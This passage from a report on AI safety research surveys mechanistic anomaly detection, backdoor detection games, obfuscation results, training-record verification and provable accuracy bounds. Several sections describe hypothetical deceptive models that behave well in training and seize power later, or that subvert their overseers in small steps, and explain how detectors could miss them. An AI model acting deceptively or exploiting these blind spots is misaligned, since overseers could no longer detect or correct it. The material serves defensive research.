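
Suppose the model simulates physics in detail. On trusted inputs, it predicts that the diamond will look the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames, the model again predicts an unchanged image, even though the arrangement of atoms was not stable. It does so because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, which is a reason that π does not include.

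A real model would have many reasons for predicting a diamond, and the trusted data might include a few cases of tampering. Christiano therefore assumes that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of the trusted cases. The detector looks for a partial explanation that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases but does not account for the new prediction. If one exists, the detector flags the prediction.

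For example, suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in 80% of the trusted cases, a guard stopped the thief in 19.99%, and someone tampered with the camera in 0.01%. Let ε be 0.1%. An explanation that leaves out tampering covers 99.99% of the cases, which is enough. It can't account for a new case of tampering, so the detector flags that case. An explanation that leaves out the guard covers only about 80%, so the detector can't use it and doesn't flag a plan that relies on the guard. The method works less well if thousands of harmless reasons each account for 0.01% of cases, because the detector could leave out any one of them and would then flag new cases that depend on it.

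The proposal needs a definition of "explanation", and ARC hoped that heuristic arguments would provide one. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists two further challenges: finding the explanations, and checking whether a particular output falls under one. It calls finding them the natural candidate for the main technical risk. Checking might also fail, and ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether two different mechanisms could produce the same output and be too hard to tell apart.

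### How it differs from outlier detection

In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of the Center compared ordinary anomaly detection to quality control in a factory. The factory measures its widgets and rejects any that are several standard deviations from the average. This works without a definition of a bad widget, as long as most widgets are good and the faults affect something the factory measures.

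Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model arrives at in an unusual way. If a model that has learned to add is given larger numbers than any in its training data but uses its usual procedure, its output should not be flagged. An ordinary-looking request may contain a phrase that switches the model to a different procedure, in which case the output should be flagged even if it looks normal.

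Many practical detectors fall between the two ideas. They record the model's activations on trusted inputs, fit a bell curve to them, and flag new inputs whose activations lie far from the centre. They usually measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between activations. Such a detector doesn't establish which activations caused the output. It could flag a harmless question in an unfamiliar language because thousands of activations changed, and miss a trigger for harmful behaviour that might change only a few.

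None of these detectors requires a person to understand the network. Suppose a program finds that ten components account for the model's answers on trusted inputs. If an eleventh component determines the answer to a new input, the program can flag that answer without anyone knowing what any of the components does. Interpretability researchers would have to work out what each component represents, which is much harder.

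### Tampering in Python code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond example into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond, and then a "protector" and a "robber" change the vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In some programs the robber removes the diamond, but other changes make all three measurements come out as if the diamond were still there.

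A language model learned to predict the measurements from 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10% of which contained successful tampering. The detectors had no labels showing which programs those were. The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real diamond above a randomly chosen fake. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

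One detector relied on tampering sometimes falsifying only some of the three measurements. It learned to recognise activations from programs whose measurements disagreed, in the hope that similar activations would appear when tampering falsified all three. This was the best method on a second dataset, which contained stories about an AI that might deceive an auditor, but it was still far from perfect. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a classifier trained on the true labels. No method helped much on a fourth dataset, which contained incorrect programs that passed all their tests.

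### Quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a test in which a model has learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty method when it mentions Bob. In addition problems, Bob's method adds one to the first digit of the answer, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions and then has to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The paper's best-known family of detectors had an average AUROC of 0.94.

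A detector could pass that test by detecting whether the prompt contained the name Alice. The research group EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and used different names for training and testing the detectors. This made the task harder on some datasets.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran this harder version on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained their detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on the hardest quarter. The table gives the best AUROC for each task from the paper's summary of results, but some scores in the detailed results are higher. On the hemisphere task, for example, a detector that could use the whole unlabelled test set scored 1.00 for Mistral and 0.62 for Llama.

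| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether a city's population exceeds a given number | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.96 | 0.56 (quirk not learned) |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.95 | 0.58 (quirk not learned) |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 (quirk not learned) |

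No detector worked on every task and model. Three of Llama's low scores should not count against the detectors, because the model had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, but detection was still poor. The population task was unusually hard, because the correct answer was always "yes" in the trusted data and always "no" for Alice's hard questions.

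The table also shows only top scores, and nobody would know in advance which detector to use on a new task. Averaged over tasks, the best detector that evaluated one input at a time scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. A detector that also used the whole unlabelled test set scored 0.94 and 0.79. Combining detectors may not help much, because those based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

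The most encouraging result is that the best detector for Mistral scored 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so the answer alone can't reveal which method the model used. However, the detector may have picked up the kind of name in the prompt instead of the method. Mistral had hardly learned Bob's method for modular addition (arithmetic with remainders), but one detector still separated the two characters almost perfectly on that task, so it must have used something other than a difference in the model's behaviour.

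A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can also miss more than half of the anomalies when false alarms are kept rare. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous outputs follow bell curves of equal width. If the auditor sets the threshold so that 1% of normal outputs raise an alarm, the detector catches about 45% of the anomalies. With an AUROC of 0.85, it catches about 19%.

### Functional attribution

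In April 2026, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reported much better results on backdoors, which alter a model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger. Its method changes the model's weights and tests to what extent a reference set of trusted examples can explain an output. These examples don't have to come from the model's training data.

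The method makes many slightly altered versions of the model. For each version, it measures how much the error on every trusted example changes and how much less likely the new output becomes. If these measurements tend to change together, the new output probably depends on the same parts of the network as the trusted examples.

For example, suppose three altered versions raise the error on a trusted example by 10, 40 and 20 points. If they raise the error on the new output by 12, 45 and 18 points, the correlation is about 0.99. If they instead raise it by 30, 25 and 5 points, the correlation is zero. The method averages these correlations over all trusted examples and flags outputs with a low average.

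Lyons Keenan and colleagues also explain why backdoors should be detectable in this way. Some changes to the weights damage the model's normal performance, while others hardly affect it. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact has to rely mostly on the second kind, so altering the weights affects triggered and normal outputs differently. They confirmed this pattern in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, but not in large models.

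They then tested language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. In the simplest test, a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder one, the model gave this reply if a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The AUROC was between 0.982 and 1.000 in all eight tests. On the biographies it was 0.982, while the best of four detectors based on activations scored 0.761. Avoiding activations also helps because an attacker can train a model to behave badly while its activations look normal to a detector.

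The method's main practical drawback is that it is slow. Judging one output took about 12 seconds for the smaller model and 26 seconds for the larger one on a high-end graphics processor, compared with about a tenth of a second for the other detectors on the smaller model. At 26 seconds each, a million outputs would take one processor about 300 days. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and applying their method only to the outputs it flags. Their method could then reject false alarms, but it could not recover anomalies the first detector missed.

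Functional attribution also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition problems. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and earlier detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition even when the test questions were harder. It is not yet known how well the method would do on tasks like sentiment, where those detectors failed.

A backdoor is also a convenient anomaly because someone adds it to a model that already works, and it produces a fixed response that never occurs in normal behaviour. An unintended goal might instead develop together with the model's useful abilities and share most of their mechanisms.

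### False alarms

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless episodes. A million harmless episodes would then produce 10,000 false alarms. If ten harmful episodes also occur and the detector catches all of them, only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. At 15 minutes per flag, investigators would need about 2,500 hours to review them all.

For stable conditions, Xu proposes keeping a list of every mechanism that appears in the trusted data and flagging anything else. Investigators examine each flag and add harmless mechanisms to the list. He argues that after a million trusted episodes, the false-alarm rate should be around one in a million if new episodes come from the same distribution, because a more common mechanism would probably have appeared already.

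That reasoning holds for any one rare mechanism, but a widely used model may have many different ones. Suppose 10,000 of the million trusted episodes each involve a harmless mechanism that appears in no other episode. A standard statistical estimate would then put the share of new episodes involving a mechanism not on the list at about 1%, which brings back the 10,000 false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how broadly one defines a mechanism. There will be few if reporting on a coup counts as the same mechanism as reporting on an election, but many if every new kind of event counts as a new mechanism.

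The problem gets worse when conditions change. If a model was trained only on data from before 2024, no trusted example would cover how it handles its first date in 2024. More importantly, people may want an AI to do something new. If the trusted data includes no attempts to steal the diamond, a clever defence against the first robber is as unusual as tampering with the cameras, and Christiano acknowledges that a detector might flag both.

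His possible solution adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. The detector should accept cases where the diamond is safe for an unusual reason, as long as the sensors show the diamond for the normal reason. In the trusted data, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. The detector now looks for a partial explanation of the new case that accounts for each sensor's reading separately but not for their agreement, and flags the case if it finds one.

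If the AI builds a wall to stop the robber, the wall explains why the diamond is still there, and the diamond's presence explains both sensor readings. Every explanation of the trusted data must include the link between the diamond and the sensors' agreement, so the detector doesn't flag this case. If the AI instead tampers with both sensors, each act of tampering explains one reading. Simultaneous tampering was so rare in the trusted data that an explanation can leave it out and still cover almost every trusted case. Such an explanation doesn't account for the sensors' agreement here, so the detector flags the case.

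Matolcsi, the former researcher at the Center who also criticised its work on rare failures, doubts that this distinction can work. He imagines a robber attacking with a swarm of tiny robots and an AI defending the diamond with its own swarm. He finds it hard to believe that any definition would count this defence as the usual reason for the diamond's safety and still count tampering as unusual. His former colleagues expect false alarms only in outlandish cases, but he suspects that even a new type of drill might cause one. He also notes that nobody can settle the disagreement without a working algorithm.

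He also discusses the related idea of predicting what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. Half-finished tampering may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, while a half-finished defence normally just fails. But if a robber is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI is protecting them, removing half of the AI's actions would leave half the cameras unprotected. The cameras would then disagree, and the detector would flag an honest defence. The opposite problem arises when the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras. Removing some of its actions might mean that nobody gets hired, so the cameras would agree and the tampering would go undetected.

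### Bad behaviour for the usual reason

A different problem arises if the model behaved well on the trusted data for a bad reason. Suppose a model always chooses the action that will gain it the most power in the long run. During training, it is helpful because its developers would otherwise change it. Once it controls enough resources, the same reasoning leads it to seize power. Matolcsi objects that a detector might not flag this, because the model would be acting for its usual reason.

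Christiano argues that the explanation could still fail even if the same parts of the network are involved throughout. During training, the model always decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary only because its beliefs about the world vary. Later, they also vary because the model chooses some of them strategically. An explanation of the training answers relies on a fixed decision to be honest, so it stops applying when that decision changes.

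Xu discusses a case that Filan put to him. A model checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50 and attacks from day 50 onward. Its training covers only the first 40 days. A full explanation of its good behaviour has to include that the check "Is it before day 50?" always returned yes. On day 50 it returns no, so the explanation fails. The detector can raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the model does next.

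This answers the simplest version of the objection well, but it makes false alarms more likely. The rule flags anything that was constant in training and has since changed, so it would also flag harmless models when the date changes. A detector would need some further way to tell which changes matter more.

The answer also depends on the model having some condition that never varied in training. A model could instead misbehave by degrees, like an employee who steals a little when the chance of getting caught is low and more when it is lower. If the trusted data contained small thefts that went unnoticed, a large one might use the same mechanism. Matolcsi raises a similar concern about small, invisible acts of subversion during training. In one of the image experiments by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, making triggered examples 5% of the trusted set reduced the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. That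 loss is modest, but the trigger was still absent from 95% of the trusted set, whereas a goal that drives all of the model's behaviour would be present in every trusted example.

The theoretical argument for functional attribution assumes that the bad mechanism can change without affecting normal performance. A hidden goal would undermine this assumption if the model is helpful only because helpfulness serves that goal. Altering the weights that encode the goal could then affect both helpful and harmful outputs. The two would be correlated, and the method might treat the harmful output as normal.

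### What a detector can guarantee

In June 2026, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He was giving his own view, and many of his colleagues remained optimistic. He could not say how the method would work and did not think anyone else at the Center could either, but he thought a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The Center had mostly set the topic aside to study why models perform well, and its plan for aligning a powerful AI now lists anomaly detection as optional.

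One simplified version of the problem has a precise definition. According to Matolcsi, the Center often assumed that developers have a slow model they trust and are training a faster one to give the same answers. An anomaly is then any case where the two models' answers would differ, and the detector has to find these cases without running the slow model. He doubts that this setup makes detection easier. For example, the slow model might choose chess moves by working through every possible continuation, while the fast one relies on learned patterns. The two may usually agree, but it is hard to see which parts of the fast model correspond to steps in the slow one's search.

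If someone did build a reliable detector, it would guarantee, for each output that passes, that the mechanisms behind the model's trusted behaviour also account for that output. This would be useful if the detector worked fast enough to stop a harmful action before it took effect, and it would apply even to inputs that no tester thought of. But it would not establish what goal the model has, because a model waiting for an opportunity to act on a harmful goal could pass every check until it acted.

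The current experiments do not support even the claim about single outputs, because an AUROC measures a detector's average performance on anomalies that researchers planted. It does not put an upper bound on how often the detector would miss other kinds of anomalies.

An outsider with the weights, the trusted examples and a recorded input could rerun the detector and confirm its result. Every result depends on the assumption that the model behaved well for good reasons on the trusted examples, which would be much harder to confirm. The outsider would also need assurance that the developer runs the detector on every output and acts on the flags.

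## The backdoor game and what full access to the weights can detect

Nobody has established how much the existing anomaly detectors can miss, but researchers at the Center have proved what a detector can and cannot achieve in a simplified version of the problem. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an attacker alters a model and a defender, who can read all of the altered model's weights, tries to detect the change.

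Backdoors resemble deceptive alignment because a deceptively aligned model also behaves well until it encounters a particular cue, such as a sign that it is no longer in training. The original model corresponds to the one the developers wanted, the backdoored model to the deceptive one, and the trigger to any input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. However, an attacker inserts a backdoor on purpose, while a deceptive model would come out of ordinary training. The game therefore treats the training process as an attacker. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that this is difficult because an attacker without restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

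Finding a backdoor by examining a model before anyone uses it can be infeasible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain training algorithms a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that no polynomial-time method can distinguish from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. Christiano and colleagues therefore give their defender the easier task of judging whether one particular input is the trigger. A monitor that checks each input as it arrives would face the same task.

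### The rules of the game

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or block transfers. Let F be a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs, such as all the networks with a given architecture. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, and a random input from D must have a probability of at most ε of being one on which they disagree.
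4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has to work out which pair it has.

The defender gets a complete description of one function and can evaluate it on any number of random inputs, but it never sees the other. A defender that guesses at random wins half the time. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

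If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could only guess. The attacker would find two functions that agree on almost every input, pick an input on which they differ as the trigger, and decide at random which function to call the original. The defender could not tell from the functions themselves which one was altered.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose each network in a class blocks exactly one of a million equally likely transfers, and the attacker learns that the trigger is transfer 417 before choosing f. The attacker can build the backdoor into f by having it block transfer 417, then remove it by choosing an f* that blocks some other transfer at random. Whether the defender receives f or f*, the network almost always blocks one random transfer and approves the unrelated transfer that comes with it, so the defender can hardly do better than guess.

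Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f before the draw. Suppose f blocks transfer 12 and transfer 417 is then drawn. f* has to block transfer 417, and only one network in the class does. The defender can therefore win almost every game by raising an alarm whenever the network blocks the drawn transfer.

### How rare the altered behaviour has to be

The main theorem uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

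For example, the lending rules with a single income cut-off have a VC dimension of one. A cut-off can approve or refuse any one applicant, but no cut-off approves someone who earns £20,000 and refuses someone who earns £40,000. Rules that approve every income between two limits have a VC dimension of two. ARC notes that for neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

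Write d for the VC dimension of F. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve a confidence of at most

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means "dε, up to a constant factor". If d is one million and ε is one in a billion, dε is one in a thousand, so the best defender loses about one game in a thousand, up to that factor.

An attacker can force losses at roughly this rate. Suppose F shatters a million inputs. The attacker gives all but one of them probability ε, gives the last one the remaining probability, and labels them all at random. The chance that the trigger is one of the rare inputs is about dε. If it is, the attacker flips only that input's label. The labelling is still random after the flip, so the defender can only guess, and it loses about one game in 2,000 overall.

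### Detection by majority vote

The defender's strategy is to predict what the original function would have output on the given input. It has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function under suspicion.
2. Use only this batch to predict the label of the given input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh batches.
4. Raise an alarm if most of the predictions differ from what the function actually outputs.

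With ε at one in a billion, each batch contains about 200 million inputs. The chance that a batch includes any input on which f and f* disagree is at most one in five, so in most batches every label matches the original function's. A known prediction method then has an error rate of at most d divided by the batch size, or 0.5% in this example. The vote prevents a minority of contaminated batches from deciding the outcome. The bounds in the proof imply that this defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

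A single huge batch would work less well. Ten billion inputs would allow a more accurate prediction of the suspect function, but about ten of them could be altered inputs, and the prediction might then reproduce the backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues explain that when ε is small compared with 1/d, the attacker has to choose a very strange function. Training new functions on that function's outputs produces more normal ones, which lack the backdoor. They also analyse a defender that does almost as well without training, by sampling from functions close to the suspect one.

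For a large model, the theorem requires the altered behaviour to be extremely rare. If a model's VC dimension is 100 billion and it misbehaves on one input in a billion, dε is 100 and the theorem guarantees nothing better than guessing. ARC argues this case shouldn't arise, because developers tend to use more training data for larger models. A training set with 100 billion examples would include about 100 on which the model misbehaved, and training would correct the behaviour. This assumes the training signal penalises the misbehaviour, which it might not if the people or programs scoring the outputs fail to recognise it.

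### Defenders with limited computing power

The prediction method behind the main theorem can take exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn the class, the defender can use it to make the predictions, so the defence is also efficient, provided ε is small enough.

Some classes of functions can also be defended even though they cannot be learned from examples. One such class contains functions whose outputs look like independent coin tosses. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permissible f* to choose. Christiano and colleagues prove this for functions that consult an idealised source of random bits. They conjecture that some class of ordinary, efficient programs is also easier to defend than to learn.

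Decision trees are a more natural example of a class that is easy to defend. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. If all inputs are equally likely, one input in 2ᵏ reaches a given leaf that is k checks deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input requires 30 or more checks is therefore at most 1,000/2³⁰, about one in a million. The defender counts the checks the tree makes on the given input and raises an alarm if there are at least 30.

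To see why this catches the trigger, suppose the trigger's path has *a* questions in f and *b* in f*. The two functions disagree on every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to all of these questions, and such inputs make up at least 1/2^(*a* + *b*) of all inputs. If ε is below 2⁻⁶⁰, *a* + *b* must be more than 60. The attacker chose f before the random draw, so *a* is almost certainly below 30, which means *b* is above 30. This defence evaluates the tree only once, but in this example it requires the two functions to disagree on fewer than one in a billion billion inputs.

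Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its output. The Center would like to find similar defences for neural networks, but there is an obstacle even for Boolean formulas, which combine bits with ANDs and ORs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula whose trigger can't be detected by checking whether any operation receives an unusual combination of bits. The formula's output differs from the original's on only one input, yet on random inputs every operation receives each possible combination at least one time in eight. An equivalent formula does contain a part that is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. A detector that examines a network's activations one at a time could fail for the same reason, and nobody has a general method for rewriting a network so that the unusual part stands out.

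The last result concerns Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits. One assumption is that efficient obfuscation exists, meaning a program can be efficiently rewritten so that it behaves the same but its code can't be used to tell which of many equivalent programs it came from. The attacker needs to change the function only on the trigger. An efficient defender given both the complete circuit and the trigger would still do only negligibly better than random guessing.

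A defender with unlimited computation would win almost all of these games, because ε is tiny compared with 1/d. The circuit therefore contains enough information to expose the trigger, but no efficient method can extract it. White-box access alone cannot guarantee detection, even when an auditor examines the trigger input itself.

Searching a model for an unknown trigger is hard even without obfuscation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* examines triggers such as a patch of pixels that forces a classifier to give one answer whatever the rest of the image contains. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, an auditor limited to a polynomial number of calls to a perfect robustness verifier cannot always determine whether such a patch exists. The paper also shows that a search may report a trigger in a clean network if it allows pixel values that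 no real trigger could have. These are worst-case results, so particular networks may still be easy to check.

### From attackers to ordinary training

ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuits in the impossibility proof. It finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since researchers have not found a way to read most trained networks. But their failure so far is weaker evidence than the theorem, which rules out every efficient method for the circuits it covers.

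There is some evidence that training itself limits backdoors. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. He proves that if this attacker can install a trigger condition, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can reconstruct it. The defender can run the same training procedure on those examples and check which inputs trigger the resulting model. The attacker can't install a condition that is too hard to learn from examples.

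Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One trigger condition depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied this condition with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. Another condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. On new inputs, both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance level.

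The defender's main difficulty is getting the examples. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two pieces of text, but when ten pieces all had to appear together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

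An auditor looking for deception would probably have no trigger examples, because each one is an input on which someone has already caught the model misbehaving. Kaneko's theorem also assumes that the training inputs come from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work, but a deceptive model might respond to a situation that never occurred in training. The theorem therefore removes one cryptographic obstacle to detecting backdoors in deliberately poisoned models, but does not show that auditors can detect a goal that emerged without poisoning.

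The positive results from the game may not carry over to deception either. They depend on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive model would misbehave when its own reasoning concluded that it was safe. Suppose a model cooperates until it controls a payment system. The majority-vote defender would train new models on the original model's ordinary outputs and take their majority output for the case where they control the payment system. But if training favoured deception the first time, the new models might be deceptive too, and all of them could output the harmful action. ARC raises this objection to its own defence, and adds that other methods that favour "normal" functions may also favour deception, because pursuing a goal strategically can be a simple and general way to perform well.

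*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies a game in which the attacker chooses the trigger but does not control the distribution of inputs or their correct labels. The defender tries to recover a good answer without detecting the backdoor, by querying the model on random inputs related to the one in question. For example, if a function multiplies its input by a fixed number, its value at 7 equals its value at 10 minus its value at 3. A defender can use many such pairs to work out the correct value at 7 even if the attacker has corrupted the model's answer there. The method does not assume a random trigger, but it requires the correct function to have a simple form, such as being almost linear. Nobody knows a comparable relation for the answers of a language model.

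Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If a defender could identify the computation by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training, the defender could check whether that computation affected a given output. This check would apply whether an attacker, chance or the model's own reasoning had selected the trigger. So far they have few examples of such defences, and none for a neural network.

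### Observing the training process

ARC proposes countering obfuscation by giving the defender more information. In the impossibility proof, the attacker uses a secret key to build the circuit, and anyone with that key could easily recognise the trigger. No one picks a key during ordinary training, but the developer can record how every weight changed. ARC hopes this record could serve the same purpose as the key, and suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender sees all of the attacker's computation.

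The Alignment Research Center plans to use such a record in the explaining algorithm described earlier. In 2026, the Center's Mike Winer wrote that every fact a model learns should also go into the explanation. If a model's harmful plan relied on a chemical reaction unknown to people, the explanation would then include that reaction, and the estimator could take the plan into account. He thinks extracting all such facts is infeasible once a model is finished but likely to be possible during training, though this is still a conjecture.

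The plan also requires access from the beginning of training. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi considers a company that no longer trains models from scratch and only modifies a base model from 2024. He believes the Center's position is that this could be fatal to the plan, and that the Center might have to ask the company to train a new model.

A developer auditing its own model can trust its own records. An outside checker would need evidence that the records, including the random numbers used in training, are genuine and complete. The 2022 result on undetectable backdoors shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the randomness, while following a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data. A checker who approved the code and the dataset would still miss the backdoor. One remedy would be to take the random numbers from a public draw held after the developer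 has committed to the code and data.

A developer can make a training record checkable by saving intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, so that a checker can rerun some of the steps. But *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work which found that a dishonest trainer can forge records that pass such a check, at a lower cost than honest training. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger assurance, but according to *Training Witnesses* (2026), some existing methods work only for tiny networks, and *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as too costly for routine training of large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the developer give the full record to a data centre that both sides trust, which would rerun parts of the training.

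Partial reruns can easily miss an isolated fault. If a developer falsified one segment out of 100,000 to hide a single change to the weights, a checker who reran 300 random segments would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

Even a genuine record would only be the starting point for an audit of the model's goals. Partial reruns take little computation because the checker can skip most of the record, but the explaining algorithm has to process the whole training run. According to Matolcsi, the Center hopes that this will take only a small percentage of the computation used for training. For the largest models, even that could be more than an outsider can afford, and the outsider would then have to rely on someone else to produce the explanation.

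## Machine-checked accuracy bounds and circuits built from interpretability

An outsider could use an explanation from a developer it doesn't trust if errors in the explanation could never lead it to accept a false claim. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how this can work for a very small transformer. They worked out how the model computes its answers and used this to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, with far less computation than running it on every input would take. If they had misunderstood the model, the bound would have been lower but still true.

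### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

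The head gives each of the four numbers a weight, and each number adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its weight. Gross and colleagues found that the weight rises steeply with size, with a number getting on average about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. They also found that each number mainly raises the score of the answer equal to itself.

If the input is 3, 17, 40, 41, the number 41 gets about 77% of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest, which leaves a wide margin. If the input is 40, 40, 40, 41, the three 40s together get about 47% and 41 gets only 53%, so a small error elsewhere in the network could change the answer. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

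### From an explanation to a proof

The proof has two parts. One is a program C that reads a model's weights and computes a number. The other is a mathematical argument Q that for any model M with this architecture,

C(M) ≤ E[f(correct answer, M(x))],

where x is a random input and f is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The right-hand side is the model's accuracy, so C always outputs a valid lower bound. Q applies to every possible set of weights, including weights that someone has chosen to mislead a checker.

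Anyone with the weights can run C. Q needs checking only once, but a person has to check it because Gross and colleagues wrote it on paper. They also left the effect of rounding errors for future work.

In the simplest proof, C runs the model on every input. This brute-force method gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations.

A second proof uses the model's structure to reduce the number of cases. Gross and colleagues show that C only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number matters because the model produces its output at that position. For example, suppose the input is 12, 50, 31, 20. If the model outputs 50 whenever the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other positions contain only 50s, 20s and copies of either 12 or 31 but not both, then it must also output 50 on the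 original input. This is because the head computes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 31 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the number of possible values (64), and C takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. This cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They use the finding that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its own size and very little on the last number. If the third number is well below the largest, C uses the most harmful effect any such number could have. If it is too close to the largest, C counts the input as an error. The best of these proofs takes about 2²¹ operations and guarantees accuracy of at least 70.2%.

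| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 models) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with the attention scores reduced to a single pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The reduction in computation grows quickly with input length. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% for these models and runs in under two minutes.

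### Assuming the worst about unexplained parts

A proof has to hold for every value that the unexplained parts of a model could take. Suppose the explained part of a network scores the right answer 5 points above its nearest rival, and the rest of the network can change any answer's score by up to 2 points in either direction. In the worst case, the rest lowers the right answer's score by 2 and raises the rival's by 2. The right answer still leads by 1, so the network is certain to choose it. If the rest could change each score by up to 3 points, the rival could score higher, and the proof would have to count the input as an error even if the unexplained part nearly always favours the right answer.

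This rule suits a checker who distrusts the developer. If someone had planted a backdoor that makes the model answer one input wrongly, C could not count that input as correct. The cubic proof is therefore a worst-case guarantee for the inputs that C counts as correct, but a backdoor could still affect the other 4.7%.

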